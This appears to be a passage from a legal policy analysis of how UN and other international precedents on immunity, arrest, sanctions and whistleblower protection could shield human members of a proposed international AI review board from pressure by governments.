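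Members of a review board would probably count as experts, as the International Court of Justice has found for members of the Human Rights Committee and similar bodies. If so, under the UN's rules, the applicant state's police could not lawfully arrest either of its two nationals on the nine-member board while they were serving.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors more protection for a shorter time. From their arrival in the inspected country until they leave, they have most of a diplomat's immunities, including immunity for private acts. Their samples and approved equipment are also inviolable. The treaty includes most of the Vienna Convention's article on immunity from courts, but leaves out the paragraph that keeps diplomats subject to their home country's courts.

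| | UN staff | UN experts on mission | Chemical weapons inspectors during an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | No general ban | Banned during the mission | Banned |
| Official words and acts | Immune | Immune, also afterwards | Immune, also afterwards |
| Private acts | No immunity | No immunity, apart from the ban on arrest | Immune, with a few exceptions for civil claims |
| Papers | Inviolable if they belong to the UN or it holds them | All inviolable | All inviolable |
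| Who can waive | Secretary-General | Secretary-General | Director-General |

This package is designed to protect inspectors in the inspected state. Back in her own country, an inspector keeps immunity for her official acts during the inspection. Beyond that, she has only the protections the treaty calls necessary for independent work, and agreements between the organisation and each state set the details. A state can also refuse a particular inspector, so it never has to accept one of its own nationals in that role. An AI agreement could copy these rules for site visits, but the UN's Section 22 is the better model for board members at home.

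### Does immunity hold at home?

Section 15 of the 1946 Convention expressly denies government delegates to the UN immunity against their own state. This makes sense because delegates represent that state. The national inspectors in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be in the same position. The articles on staff and experts contain no such exception, but they do not expressly state that immunity applies against the home state.

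The International Court of Justice came close to the question in its 1949 opinion on reparation for injuries. Members of Lehi, a Jewish armed group, had killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's Swedish mediator, in Jerusalem in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state for harm to one of its agents, since normally only the victim's state can claim it. The Court said it could, by eleven votes to four on claims for the harm to the victim. The Charter does not mention such a power, but the Court reasoned that the UN needed it. An agent who had to rely on his own state for protection might feel obliged to that state, which would undermine the independence Article 100 requires.

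The Court added that the UN's claim rests on the victim's work for the organisation, not his nationality, so the UN could bring a claim even against his own state. This reasoning supports immunity at home, but the opinion was about compensation after an injury and did not decide whether a state could prosecute its own national. In 1950 Israel paid the UN the $54,628 it had claimed and expressed regret, but it never put anyone on trial for the killing.

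### Mazilu and Romania

The case that settled the question concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian nominated by his government who sat on a UN sub-commission of independent experts. In 1985 the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and young people. He did not appear when it met in August 1987, and Romania said that he had had a heart attack. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 15 December 1989* (1989) sets out what followed.

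Mazilu wrote to the UN that the authorities had forced him to retire from his government posts and were refusing him a travel permit. He said foreign ministry officials had asked him to give up the report voluntarily, and that he and his family were under strong pressure. Romania said he had applied for disability retirement himself. His term on the sub-commission ended, and the Romanian who took a seat there offered to write the report in his place. UN telegrams did not reach Mazilu, and the UN's Bucharest office could not find him. A Romanian diplomat told the UN that the matter was between a citizen and his government. Mazilu nevertheless got his text to Geneva in instalments by various routes, and the UN published it in July 1989.

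Romania argued that a rapporteur who works only occasionally is not an expert on mission, and that an expert's immunity begins when he sets off on a journey. It conceded that an expert has some immunity in the country where he lives, but only for what he says or writes in connection with the mission.

The Court unanimously held that Section 22 applied to Mazilu. Because the section is meant to let the UN give tasks to people outside its staff and keep them independent, the Court read "mission" to cover any task, whether or not it involves travel. To decide whether experts have immunity against their own state, the Court compared the Convention's articles. Section 15 denies delegates this protection, but the articles on staff and experts contain no such exclusion. The Court explained the difference by the need for officials and experts to be independent of every state, including their own.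 It also noted that several states had entered reservations to limit their own nationals' protection, which would hardly have been necessary if nationals had none.

The argument from reservations is not conclusive, since a cautious government may opt out of a duty it does not think it has. But the wording on national service supports the Court. The exemption for delegates covers only the state they are visiting, while the exemption for staff has no such limit. States mostly conscript their own citizens, so an exemption that did not apply at home would be nearly worthless to staff.

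The UN had asked the Court only whether Section 22 applied, and the Court did not rule on whether Romania had broken it. But it said that the section covers the contacts a rapporteur needs to prepare and present a report, which is hard to reconcile with refusing a travel permit. Within ten days of the opinion, a revolution overthrew Romania's government, so nobody found out whether that government would have complied. Mazilu briefly became one of the country's new leaders.

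### Cumaraswamy and the Malaysian courts

Mazilu's case left unclear who decides whether a particular act was official. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 he gave an interview to a British magazine about certain lawsuits in Malaysia. Two companies said the resulting article defamed them and sued him for 30 million ringgit (about US$12 million) each. By November 1997 he faced four lawsuits claiming a total of 280 million ringgit.

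The International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999) reproduces the UN's account of how the rapporteur, Cumaraswamy, failed to secure immunity in a Malaysian court. In January 1997 the UN told Malaysia that he had given the interview he was being sued over in his official capacity. In March the Secretary-General confirmed this in a formal note, which Cumaraswamy filed with the trial court. Five days later Malaysia's foreign minister filed a certificate that did not mention the note and said Cumaraswamy was immune "only in respect of" words and acts in the course of his mission. This in effect left the judge to decide whether the interview qualified. In June she ruled that the Secretary-General's note was merely an opinion and had little value as evidence. She ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs at once and file his defence within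 14 days.

The UN argued that only the Secretary-General could decide whether an expert had spoken as part of his mission, and that national courts had to accept the Secretary-General's finding. That would let a Secretary-General protect almost anything an expert did, while Malaysia's view would let any national judge strip an expert of protection by reading the mission narrowly.

By fourteen votes to one, the International Court of Justice held that the Convention applied to Cumaraswamy. The interview had referred to his UN post, and the UN's human rights commission had renewed his mandate after he reported the first lawsuit to it. The Court's view of the Secretary-General's finding fell between the two sides' positions, though much closer to the UN's. The finding creates a presumption that national courts may set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The government must pass the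 finding on to its courts, which must settle the question of immunity before hearing the rest of the case. The Court also said that Cumaraswamy should not bear the costs of the litigation.

The companies still had a possible remedy, because Section 29 requires the UN to provide a way of settling disputes involving officials who have immunity. The Court said that claims for damage caused by UN agents should go through the UN's own procedure instead of a national court. An AI review body would need a similar procedure. Without one, developers could reasonably object that its reviewers could ruin their reputations with false claims.

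Malaysia had accepted the Convention without reservations, so it had to treat the opinion as decisive. Its High Court followed the opinion in 2000 and dismissed the first suit, more than three years after the UN had first asserted immunity. The plaintiffs were private parties, and the government contributed mainly by submitting an incomplete certificate. A home government could do the same to an AI reviewer by letting a friendly developer sue her and telling the court as little as possible.

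### Reservations about nationals and about the Court

A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty but opts out of part of it. Reservations are the main reason why the same Convention protects reviewers of different nationalities unequally. Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the reservations that states have made. These are the ones about their own nationals:

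| State | What it withholds |
|---|---|
| United States | Exemption from tax on UN pay and from national service, for its nationals and permanent residents |
| Laos | Exemption from tax for nationals living in Laos, and from national service for all nationals |
| Mexico | In Mexico, several privileges, including exemption from tax and national service; experts' protection covers only their official papers |
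| Türkiye | Exemption from tax for nationals on UN missions in Türkiye; UN work only defers the second part of military service |
| Canada | Exemption from tax, for citizens living in Canada |
| Armenia, Nepal, South Korea, Thailand | Exemption from national service |
| Venezuela | Any immunity for staff and experts against their own state |

Portugal withdrew its reservation about tax in 2018. Apart from Venezuela's, none of these reservations removes immunity for official words and acts, but the others still leave a government some ways to apply pressure. South Korea, for example, could call up a young engineer on the UN's staff for military service in the month of an important vote without breaching the Convention.

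Thirteen states, including China and Russia, have reservations about Section 30, which sends disputes over the Convention to the International Court of Justice and makes its opinion decisive. China's reservation gives no further detail. Russia's dates from 1953, when the Soviet Union declared that any dispute could go to the Court only if all parties agreed, and that it would not accept the Court's opinion as decisive. The United Kingdom objected to both, arguing that the Convention does not permit such reservations. Lebanon also objected to the Soviet one.

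Romania had a similar reservation and argued that the Court could not give an opinion on Mazilu's case without its consent. The Court replied that the UN had requested the opinion under its general Charter power to seek legal advice, which no state can veto, and not under Section 30. The Court therefore did not decide what effect a reservation to Section 30 has, and its opinion on Mazilu was only advisory.

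The United States and China therefore have opposite gaps. The United States withholds tax and service exemptions from its nationals but has accepted Section 30 in full. China formally withholds nothing from its nationals, but it has not agreed to let the Court settle a dispute about them. China's gap is more serious for an AI reviewer, because no binding ruling would settle a dispute about whether she was immune. An AI agreement should therefore forbid reservations to both its immunity clause and its disputes clause. If the body were outside the UN system, the agreement would also need its own arbitration clause, because only UN organs and specialised agencies can ask the Court for an opinion.

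### The power to waive

Under Sections 20 and 23, immunity exists in the interests of the UN and not for the personal benefit of staff or experts. The Secretary-General therefore has the right and the duty to waive it when he believes that it would impede the course of justice and that waiving it would not harm the UN. Only the Security Council can waive the Secretary-General's own immunity.

A review body needs the power to waive a reviewer's immunity because immunity should not protect a reviewer who sells a developer's secrets. In August 2005 Kofi Annan waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a Russian official in the UN's purchasing department, at the request of American prosecutors. Yakovlev pleaded guilty to fraud charges the same day.

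The danger is that the one person who holds this power may need the support of the government that wants a waiver. The head of the organisation can also give way more quietly, by finding that the act was not official or by never claiming immunity. Tavadian lists failure to assert immunity among the ways organisations undermine their own staff. A reviewer cannot easily correct this, since the immunity belongs to the organisation. She can still raise it as a defence in court, as Cumaraswamy did, but her argument would be very weak without her organisation's support.

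An AI agreement could let a small panel of judges from outside the reviewer's home state decide whether to waive the reviewer's immunity, and require the panel to give written reasons. It could also forbid any waiver at the home state's request while the board is considering an application from that state, unless there is evidence of bribery.

### An immunity claim from arrest to judgment

Suppose that the board member on leave from a national laboratory tells her colleagues that a proposed training run resembles a secret military project. Her government arrests her for leaking state secrets. Under rules like the UN's, her case would go through these steps:

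1. She, her family or a colleague tells the organisation. UN staff have to report violations of their immunity, and a UN instruction from 1982 covers the arrest of staff, other agents and members of their families.
2. The organisation asks the government for the charges and for access to her. It also points out that Section 22 bars the arrest itself.
3. The head of the organisation decides whether she was acting officially when she spoke. Here the answer should be yes, because she was explaining her view of a request to the people who would vote on it.
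4. The organisation sends this finding to the government, which must pass it on to the court.
5. The judge considers immunity before anything else and should dismiss the case unless there are the most compelling reasons not to. A government will probably argue that protecting military secrets is such a reason. The Court's opinion in Cumaraswamy's case leaves room for this argument, because it concerned a magazine interview and not state secrets.
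6. If the judge refuses or the government keeps her in custody, there is a dispute between the organisation and the state. A UN body can then vote to ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. In Mazilu's case the Economic and Social Council did so by 24 votes to 8, with 19 abstentions.
7. The Court gives its opinion, and the state complies or does not.

The last two steps took almost seven months in Mazilu's case and almost nine in Cumaraswamy's, even though the UN had asked for priority in both. A board that had to rule within weeks would lose her vote long before the Court answered. In Cumaraswamy's case the Council asked Malaysia to suspend all proceedings until the Court had ruled. An AI treaty could make the suspension automatic and require the state to release the reviewer in the meantime. The steps also depend on the home state's cooperation at several points, and they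 worked for Cumaraswamy because Malaysia was eventually willing to follow the Court.

### What immunity does not cover

Immunity protects a reviewer only from legal process and, for experts, from arrest and searches. It does not protect her if her laboratory dismisses her, a research council stops her grants, or a ministry withdraws the security clearance she needs for her work at home, because none of these is a legal case against her. Mazilu said he had lost his government posts, and the Court's finding that Section 22 applied to him did not restore them.

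The 1946 Convention gives reviewers' relatives very little protection. Section 18 exempts the spouses and dependants of staff from immigration restrictions and promises them help to return home in an international crisis. Only the spouses and minor children of the most senior officials share diplomatic immunity. Section 22, which covers experts, does not mention their families. A government could have tax inspectors question a reviewer's brother every week without breaching the Convention. If she is on the UN's staff, the government would be breaking its promise in Article 100 of the UN Charter not to influence her, but she would have to show that it sent the inspectors for that purpose.

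A prosecutor can also avoid the question of official acts by charging the reviewer with something unrelated to her work, such as tax evasion. The head of the organisation cannot certify that her tax return was an official act, even if the timing of the charge is suspicious. If she is an expert on mission, Section 22 still forbids the police to detain her, but only during the mission, so the prosecutor can wait until it ends.

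## When governments arrested or sanctioned international officials

A UN judge, a UN arms expert and dozens of UN aid workers have been detained in their own countries since 2016, although the UN claimed immunity for all of them. Other officials have lost their bank accounts because a foreign government objected to their work.

### Judge Akay and Turkey

Turkish police arrested Aydın Sefa Akay at his home in Istanbul in September 2016, two months after a failed coup against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Akay, a former Turkish diplomat, was a judge of the tribunal that finishes the work of the UN's war-crimes courts for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Its judges mostly work remotely, and he was on a five-judge panel reviewing the genocide conviction of a former Rwandan minister. Prosecutors accused him of belonging to the movement that the government blamed for the coup attempt. Their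 evidence included a messaging app on his phone.

The UN told Turkey that Akay had diplomatic immunity and asked it to release him and drop the case. Turkish judges extended his detention anyway, according to ABC News' *The European rights court rules Turkey's jailing of a UN judge*. On 31 January 2017 the tribunal's president, Theodor Meron, the scholar who had written about Soviet secondments, ordered Turkey to end the proceedings and free Akay within two weeks. The order was binding because the Security Council had required all states to cooperate with the tribunal. Turkey ignored it. Meron reported this to the Council in March, and the Council did nothing.

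In June 2017 a Turkish court sentenced Akay, who had been in custody for about nine months, to seven years and six months in prison, then released him while he appealed. His term on the tribunal ended in mid-2018, and EJIL: Talk!'s *On an International Judge's Immunity* notes that the Secretary-General declined to reappoint him. Meron objected publicly. Christoph Flügge, a German judge of the tribunal, later resigned partly over the case and accused the UN of giving in to Turkey. Akay lost his appeals and went back to prison. He was serving his sentence in the Black Sea city of Rize when his case reached its last court, according to AFP's *Top Europe rights court condemns Turkey over detention of UN judge* (2024).

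The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Akay on 23 April 2024. The tribunal's statute gives judges a diplomat's immunities while they are engaged on its business. Turkey's courts had treated Akay as immune only for official acts, a reading the Strasbourg judges found unconvincing. He was on tribunal business because he was working on a case from home, and a diplomat's protection covers the person, the home and private papers as well as official acts. The Secretary-General had not waived his immunity. *Aydın Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024) compares the search of a judge's home with the search of a lawyer's office, which already gets special protection. Turkey had formally suspended some human rights duties after the coup, but a state may not do this in ways that breach its other obligations under international law.

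The ruling shows that diplomatic immunity can hold against an official's own state. The tribunal's statute did not contain the Vienna Convention's exception for nationals of the host country, and the judges did not add one. An AI agreement could use the same wording for its board members, who would probably also do much of their work in their home countries.

But the judgment came far too late to be an effective remedy. It concerned Akay's arrest, his pre-trial detention and the searches, and it did not overturn his conviction. It became final in September 2024, eight years after his arrest and six years after he lost his seat.

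Meron's refusal to replace Akay while he was in custody may be more useful to an AI review body than his order to Turkey. On the nine-member board, an arrest, like a resignation, would help the applicant's state only if someone friendlier took the seat. A detained member should therefore keep her seat until she is free, and her term should be extended by the time she lost. The Rwandan's case had to wait while Akay was in prison, which was unfair to the Rwandan. On an AI board, the delay would fall on an applicant whose own government was holding the reviewer. The board should pause only requests from the detaining state, because otherwise a rival could stall everyone else's requests by arresting its own national.

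### Moncef Kartas in Tunis

Moncef Kartas, an arms expert with Tunisian and German nationality, had served since 2016 on the UN panel that investigates breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. Tunisian police arrested him when he landed in Tunis on 26 March 2019, shortly before the panel was due to send the Security Council an interim report. According to *Germany weighs in on immunity of German-Tunisian UN arms expert* (Reiter and Talmon, 2020), he was accused of gathering security information by intercepting communications and disclosing it.

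The equipment at issue included a cheap radio receiver that can pick up aircraft signals. It was a tool for his job, since the panel tracked flights suspected of carrying weapons to Libya, but the prosecutors saw it as spying equipment. An AI reviewer who came home with a data centre's power readings or chip logs could face the same accusation.

The UN said within days that the 1946 Convention covered Kartas as an expert on mission. By mid-April it had sent Tunisia four legal notes, according to Arab News' *UN 'gravely concerned' over Tunisia detention of Libya expert* (2019). A German diplomat who chaired the Security Council's Libya sanctions committee also raised the case with Tunisia's mission in New York (Security Council Report, 2019). But the UN asked to see the evidence, and it did not formally request his release and an end to the prosecution until 15 May, after it had read the file.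 News24's *UN demands Tunisia drop charges against arms expert* (2019) reports that the documents had not persuaded the UN.

Tunisia rejected the claim the next day, saying the charges had nothing to do with Kartas's UN work. A court released him on bail on 21 May, eight weeks after the arrest, but the prosecution continued, according to AFP's *Tunisia* (2019).

The UN reasonably read the file first, because the Secretary-General could not tell whether Kartas had acted officially, or whether to waive his immunity, without knowing the accusation. But the Convention's ban on arresting experts does not depend on the charge, so the UN could have demanded his release on the first day and argued about the charges afterwards. An AI body's rules should require an automatic demand for release and leave the decision on immunity from trial for later.

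### Yemeni staff in Houthi custody

The Houthis, an armed movement that few states recognise as a government, control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the north. On 31 May 2024 they began raiding homes and offices, and detained 13 UN staff and at least 50 people from other organisations. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the Houthis held 73 UN staff, all Yemeni nationals. Many had disappeared for months after their arrest.

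The number has hardly fallen since. The Houthis released two UN employees in October 2026, and The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody* cites UN figures of 70 current and five former employees still detained. At the end of that month the UN learned that Mohamed al-Shami, who worked for its human rights office, had died in custody. He had been detained since June 2024, and neither his family nor the UN had received any sign since then that he was alive. A World Food Programme employee had died in February 2025, 18 days after his arrest.

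The first cases moved towards trial in December 2025, when the Houthis sent those of three UN employees to a special criminal court. Between 18 August and early October 2026 they referred at least eight more people for prosecution, including two UN employees and a UN consultant. According to Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, the charges are espionage and aiding the enemy, which both carry the death penalty. Some families said that interrogators had extracted confessions by torture. The consultant is a doctor who had worked for the UN children's agency, and his wife told Human Rights Watch that his captors wanted him to say vaccines were tools of espionage (*Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen*, 2026). In early November the UN protested over a broadcast of another detained employee making what it called a "visibly forced statement".

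Immunity for official acts should easily apply here, since the Houthis are treating the official work itself as the crime. But the UN has little means of enforcing it, because it cannot take the Houthis to the International Court of Justice and has little to threaten them with. The UN agencies' 1987 sanction, which spares humanitarian work, would change little in a country where most UN work is humanitarian. The UN did pause its operations in one Houthi-held province in February 2025, which hurt people who depended on the aid. UN spokesman Farhan Haq said of the UN's appeals to the Security Council and to influential countries, "we haven't received the results we needed" (Yeni Şafak, *UN condemns Houthi video of detained staff 'forced statement'*, 2026).

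An AI review body could refuse to consider exemption requests from any state that was detaining one of its reviewers. Unlike suspending food aid, this would not leave people hungry. The threat would work only on governments that wanted an exemption and expected to be stopped if they went ahead without one.

### The longer record

Most imprisoned international officials are held in their own countries. Poland arrested Alicja Wesołowska, a Polish UN employee, in August 1979 when she stopped in Warsaw on her way to a new post in Mongolia. A military court sentenced her to seven years for spying, and Poland released her in 1984. The Secretary-General's yearly reports on arrested staff in the 1980s included her case. In November 2021 Ethiopia, then fighting a war in its Tigray region, detained at least 16 Ethiopian UN staff and about 70 drivers working for the World Food Programme.

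In cases like these, the official's home government is usually also the host government, so she has no other country to protect her. Kartas was luckier because his second country of nationality was on the Security Council at the time. Foreign staff can often leave, and the organisation can evacuate them. Critics quoted in The New Arab say the UN treats its Yemeni employees differently from its foreign ones.

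| Case | Immunity claimed | The authorities' answer | Time in custody | Final remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akay, Turkey | Diplomatic, as a judge on tribunal business | Immune for official acts only; membership of an armed group is not one | About nine months before conviction, then prison again after his appeals failed | A 2024 judgment that his arrest, detention and the searches were unlawful |
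| Kartas, Tunisia | Protection from arrest and trial as an expert on mission | The charges were unrelated to his UN work | Eight weeks | Bail, with the charges still standing |
| Yemeni UN staff, Houthi authorities | Functional, as UN staff | The work was a cover for espionage | Over two years for those arrested first | None for about 70 people; a few releases |

No court freed any of these people because of immunity. Kartas got out on ordinary bail and Akay after his conviction.

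### American sanctions on judges and a UN expert

A third state usually cannot arrest a reviewer, but its sanctions can make it hard for her to buy everyday things such as a train ticket. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions on foreigners who help the International Criminal Court (ICC) to investigate Americans or nationals of allied states without their governments' consent. The ICC, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. It had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former Israeli defence minister, and had authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American personnel. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member of the court.

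The United States first sanctioned the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British lawyer. (Member states voted to dismiss him in July 2026 over disputed allegations of sexual assault, according to AFP's *ICC members vote to dismiss embattled prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026).) The State Department then added his two deputies and eight judges, from countries including Canada, Uganda, Benin and France. In July 2025 it sanctioned Francesca Albanese, the Italian lawyer who reports to the UN on human rights in the Palestinian territories. In August 2026 it sanctioned the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a Senegalese trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself.

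The sanctions freeze whatever the person owns in the United States and forbid Americans and American companies to provide her with money, goods or services. Violators face up to 20 years in prison. The United States can also sanction foreign companies that help her. Dutch law allows a Dutch bank to keep a sanctioned judge as a customer, but the bank may close her account because it cannot risk losing access to dollars.

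Three of the judges, Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou, say in the *Prost v. Trump complaint* (2026) that they can no longer use credit cards or ordinary banking, book travel, or use Google or Amazon, and that some of them cannot get health insurance. They call this "the financial death penalty". Kimberly Prost, the Canadian among them, told Al Jazeera that Google Maps would not load on her phone on a London street, according to N1's *Blokirane aplikacije, zamrznuta imovina*. Albanese says she borrowed money because she could not reach her savings or earnings. Her daughter is an American citizen, so the ban on giving Albanese funds or services applies to her too.

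These accounts come from the people under sanctions, but the order's text makes them believable. The judges say the pressure has not changed their decisions. That is hard to check, and the pressure may affect future candidates for the Court more than those already there.

Immunity does little to protect International Criminal Court (ICC) judges from US sanctions, because the asset freeze is an administrative act and private companies do most of the damage by refusing to deal with the judges. The ICC's members have begun to prepare the court for losing its banks and software suppliers, and Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) says they need to do more. An AI review body would be especially vulnerable to such sanctions, because its reviewers would need cloud computing and software, markets that American companies dominate.

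The American government objects that the ICC claims power over citizens of countries that never joined it. The Court answers that its members may ask it to try crimes committed on their territory, whoever commits them. An AI body could avoid this dispute by judging only requests from states that have accepted its authority, but a state that later left the agreement could still sanction reviewers in the same way.

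Albanese is in a stronger legal position than the judges, because the 1946 Convention covers her and the United States has accepted its disputes clause in full. The UN General Assembly could therefore ask the International Court of Justice for a decisive opinion on whether sanctioning an expert for her official words breaches her immunity. There is no public report of such a request.

### What American courts have decided

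People affected by the order have sued in several American courts, with very different results.

| Who sued | Result |
|---|---|
| Two American human rights advocates, Maine, 2025 | The judge barred the government from enforcing the order against them |
| Two American law professors, New York, 2025 | The judge protected their right to help the ICC |
| Albanese's husband and daughter, Washington, 2026 | A judge suspended her sanctions in May; an appeals court restored them in June |
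| Two advocacy groups, New York, 2026 | In November the judge extended free-speech protection to everyone covered by the ban on helping the Court |
| Three ICC judges, New York, 2026 | In November the same judge refused to suspend the sanctions and dismissed all but one claim |

UN rules kept Albanese from suing in her own name, so her family sued instead, according to Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese* (2026). Richard Leon, the first judge to hear the case, held that she kept her free-speech rights while living abroad because she had substantial connections to the United States and the government was punishing her for her message. On appeal, two judges wrote that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Townhall's *Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official Go Into Effect* (2026),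 which quotes the two judges, is by a group that filed a brief supporting the government. The appeal itself is still pending.

Jesse Furman, the New York judge, issued both November rulings on the same day. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that he called the sanctions a sharp departure from America's tradition of defending international judges, but said he was "not free to second-guess" it. The claim he let continue is that the Secretary of State chose these judges arbitrarily. Hurowitz (2026) points out in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory* that the earlier rulings for Americans had protected only the people who sued.

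American law therefore now protects an American who sends evidence to the ICC much better than it protects the judge who reads it. On an AI board, an American reviewer could rely on the Constitution against her own government, as Hinton did over the loyalty checks. A Kenyan reviewer sanctioned for voting against an American company would have almost no legal argument to make in an American court, and no other court could unfreeze her account.

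### Rimšēvičs and the EU Court of Justice

In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of taking a bribe. As governor, he sat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. The office released him on bail two days later but banned him from acting as governor and from leaving the country without permission. He later got his job back by court order.

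Under the EU statute that governs the ECB and the national central banks, a state may remove a central bank governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor or the ECB can challenge the removal directly before the EU Court of Justice within two months, and in this case both did.

Latvia argued that it had only suspended Rimšēvičs during a criminal investigation, not dismissed him, so the Court had no jurisdiction. The Court disagreed in its judgment of 26 February 2019. It reasoned that a government could put as much pressure on a governor by suspending him as by dismissing him, and that a suspension with no end date could last until his term expired. The rule would be useless if a state could avoid it by calling a dismissal a suspension.

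The Court then asked whether Latvia had shown sufficient signs of serious misconduct. It did not try the bribery case or require proof of guilt, but it did require evidence, and Latvia had supplied none that supported the accusation. The judges therefore annulled the ban on Rimšēvičs acting as governor. The Court normally declares that a state has broken EU law and leaves the state to correct the breach. Here it struck down a national decision itself, because a governor is partly an officer of an EU body and the statute had created a special action to protect him. He returned to work and served until his term ended that December.

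The judgment did not stop the criminal investigation. In 2021 the Court held that bribery is not an official act, so a governor's immunity does not cover it. A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs in 2023, and he appealed. The case is more persuasive as a model because a state could still prosecute a governor it believed to be corrupt, but could not remove him from office without showing some evidence to judges it did not control.

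### What a similar court would need

Akay also had a binding order in his favour, and Turkey ignored it. Latvia complied because its own courts and officials must apply EU law, because the EU can fine states that disobey judgments, and because it needed the trust of the other members of the euro. A court for AI reviewers would need several features of the EU's arrangement:

1. The reviewer and the review body can each bring a case, so that she still has a remedy if the head of the body would rather not offend her government.
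2. The court looks at the effect of a measure. An arrest, a travel ban, a cancelled security clearance or a dismissal from a laboratory would all count if they stopped her from doing the job.
3. The state has to produce evidence of serious misconduct. She does not have to prove its motive, which defeated Yakimetz.
4. The court can cancel the measure itself, and the member states' courts and police must treat it as cancelled.
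5. The state loses something it values if it disobeys, such as the right to submit exemption requests.

The fourth would be the hardest to obtain, since neither the United States nor China has accepted a foreign court with that power over its police. The fifth could partly substitute for it. None of them would help a reviewer sanctioned by a state outside the agreement, because the judgment would not bind that state.

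The weak point of the Latvian precedent is that Rimšēvičs waited a year for judgment, and the ECB had to ask for temporary relief in the meantime. In July 2018 the Court ordered Latvia to let him name a substitute for the ECB's meetings. This arrangement would work badly for an AI board if the reviewer had to choose the substitute under pressure from the government that had suspended her. A better temporary order would keep her seat open and stop the board from ruling on her state's requests until the judges decided her case, which would give the government a reason to want a quick hearing.

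## Protection for reviewers who report pressure

Courts and organisations can act against a government's pressure only if someone tells them about it. The reviewer is often the only witness, and speaking up may harm her more than staying quiet. The UN has a policy to protect people who report problems, but its drafters were mainly concerned with retaliation by managers.

### Misconduct, breaches and pressure

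UN staff have a duty to report misconduct inside the organisation, such as a reviewer's head of department telling an engineer to raise a safety score.

Suppose instead that she finds out on a site visit that a company has secretly trained a model far above the limit. Inspectorates have procedures for reporting such a breach of the agreement. Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors report breaches to the Director General, who must pass them to the Board of Governors. But if she heard about the training run from old colleagues at home, her country's secrecy law may forbid her to report it. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides asylum for people in that position.

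A diplomat may telephone a reviewer about a vote. Article 100 of the UN Charter and similar clauses forbid the call but set up no procedure for reporting it.

| What she reports | Who receives the report | Who protects her |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct by colleagues or managers | Internal investigators, the head of human resources or the head of her department | The organisation, under its policy against retaliation |
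| A state's breach of the agreement | The head of the organisation, then its governing body | The organisation, if she learned of the breach at work |
| Pressure from her own government | Nobody in particular; in practice a manager or the legal office | The organisation can protest on her behalf |

### The UN policy step by step

Kofi Annan introduced the UN's first policy against retaliation in 2005. According to Stoyanova, this followed revelations that staff had been reporting extensive corruption for years without result. The bulletin now in force is the United Nations' *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017), cited as ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1. It defines retaliation as harm to someone's job or working conditions that is meant to punish, intimidate or injure them for making a report or helping an investigation. It also prohibits threatening or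 recommending such harm.

1. A staff member, intern, UN Volunteer, individual contractor or consultant reports wrongdoing. They must act in good faith, offer evidence for a reasonable suspicion, and report within six years of learning about it.
2. The report goes to the UN's internal investigators, the head of human resources, the head of the department concerned or, in cases of sexual exploitation, a special contact person.
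3. If the investigators see a risk of retaliation, they can alert the UN Ethics Office with the person's consent. The office can then ask senior managers to watch how colleagues treat the person.
4. Someone who suffers retaliation asks the Ethics Office for protection within six months of finding out.
5. The office aims to decide within 30 days of receiving all the information whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify an investigation. It asks whether the person made a protected report and whether the report contributed to the harm.
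6. If there is a case, the investigators aim to finish within 120 days. In the meantime, the Ethics Office can recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the harmful decision, move the person with their consent, or put a staff member on leave with full pay.
7. The Ethics Office reviews the investigators' findings. It concludes that there was retaliation unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the administration would have made the same decision anyway, or did not mean to punish anyone.
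8. The office recommends remedies, such as cancelling the decision, reinstating the person or disciplining whoever retaliated. The head of department has 30 days to respond. If the office is not satisfied, it can go to the Secretary-General, who has another 30.

Someone whose request fails at the 30-day stage has another 30 days to ask the head of another UN body's ethics office to review it. Staff cannot challenge the Ethics Office's recommendations before the UN's tribunals, but they can challenge what managers do, or fail to do, in response.

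A person who goes to the press or a government is protected only if three conditions are met. First, the outside report must be necessary to prevent a serious danger to public health and safety, damage to the UN's work or a breach of law. Second, the person must have been unable to use the internal channels, for instance because they had reason to expect retaliation from whoever would receive the report, or because the UN had not told them the status of an earlier report within six months. Third, they must not have accepted any payment. A reviewer who believed that a training run was dangerous might meet the first condition, but six months is far too long to wait if the board votes in a few weeks.

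The main procedure is also slow. Its stated time limits, from the first review to the Secretary-General's reply, add up to 210 days, and the Ethics Office has no time limit for reviewing the investigation.

### Why the policy does not restrain governments

A reviewer's report of a diplomat's threat is probably protected. The English text of the earlier 2017 version of the United Nations' *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* covers "wrongdoing by any person" that would clearly harm the organisation. The UN Ethics Office's summary for staff, *Protection against retaliation*, still describes the policy this way.

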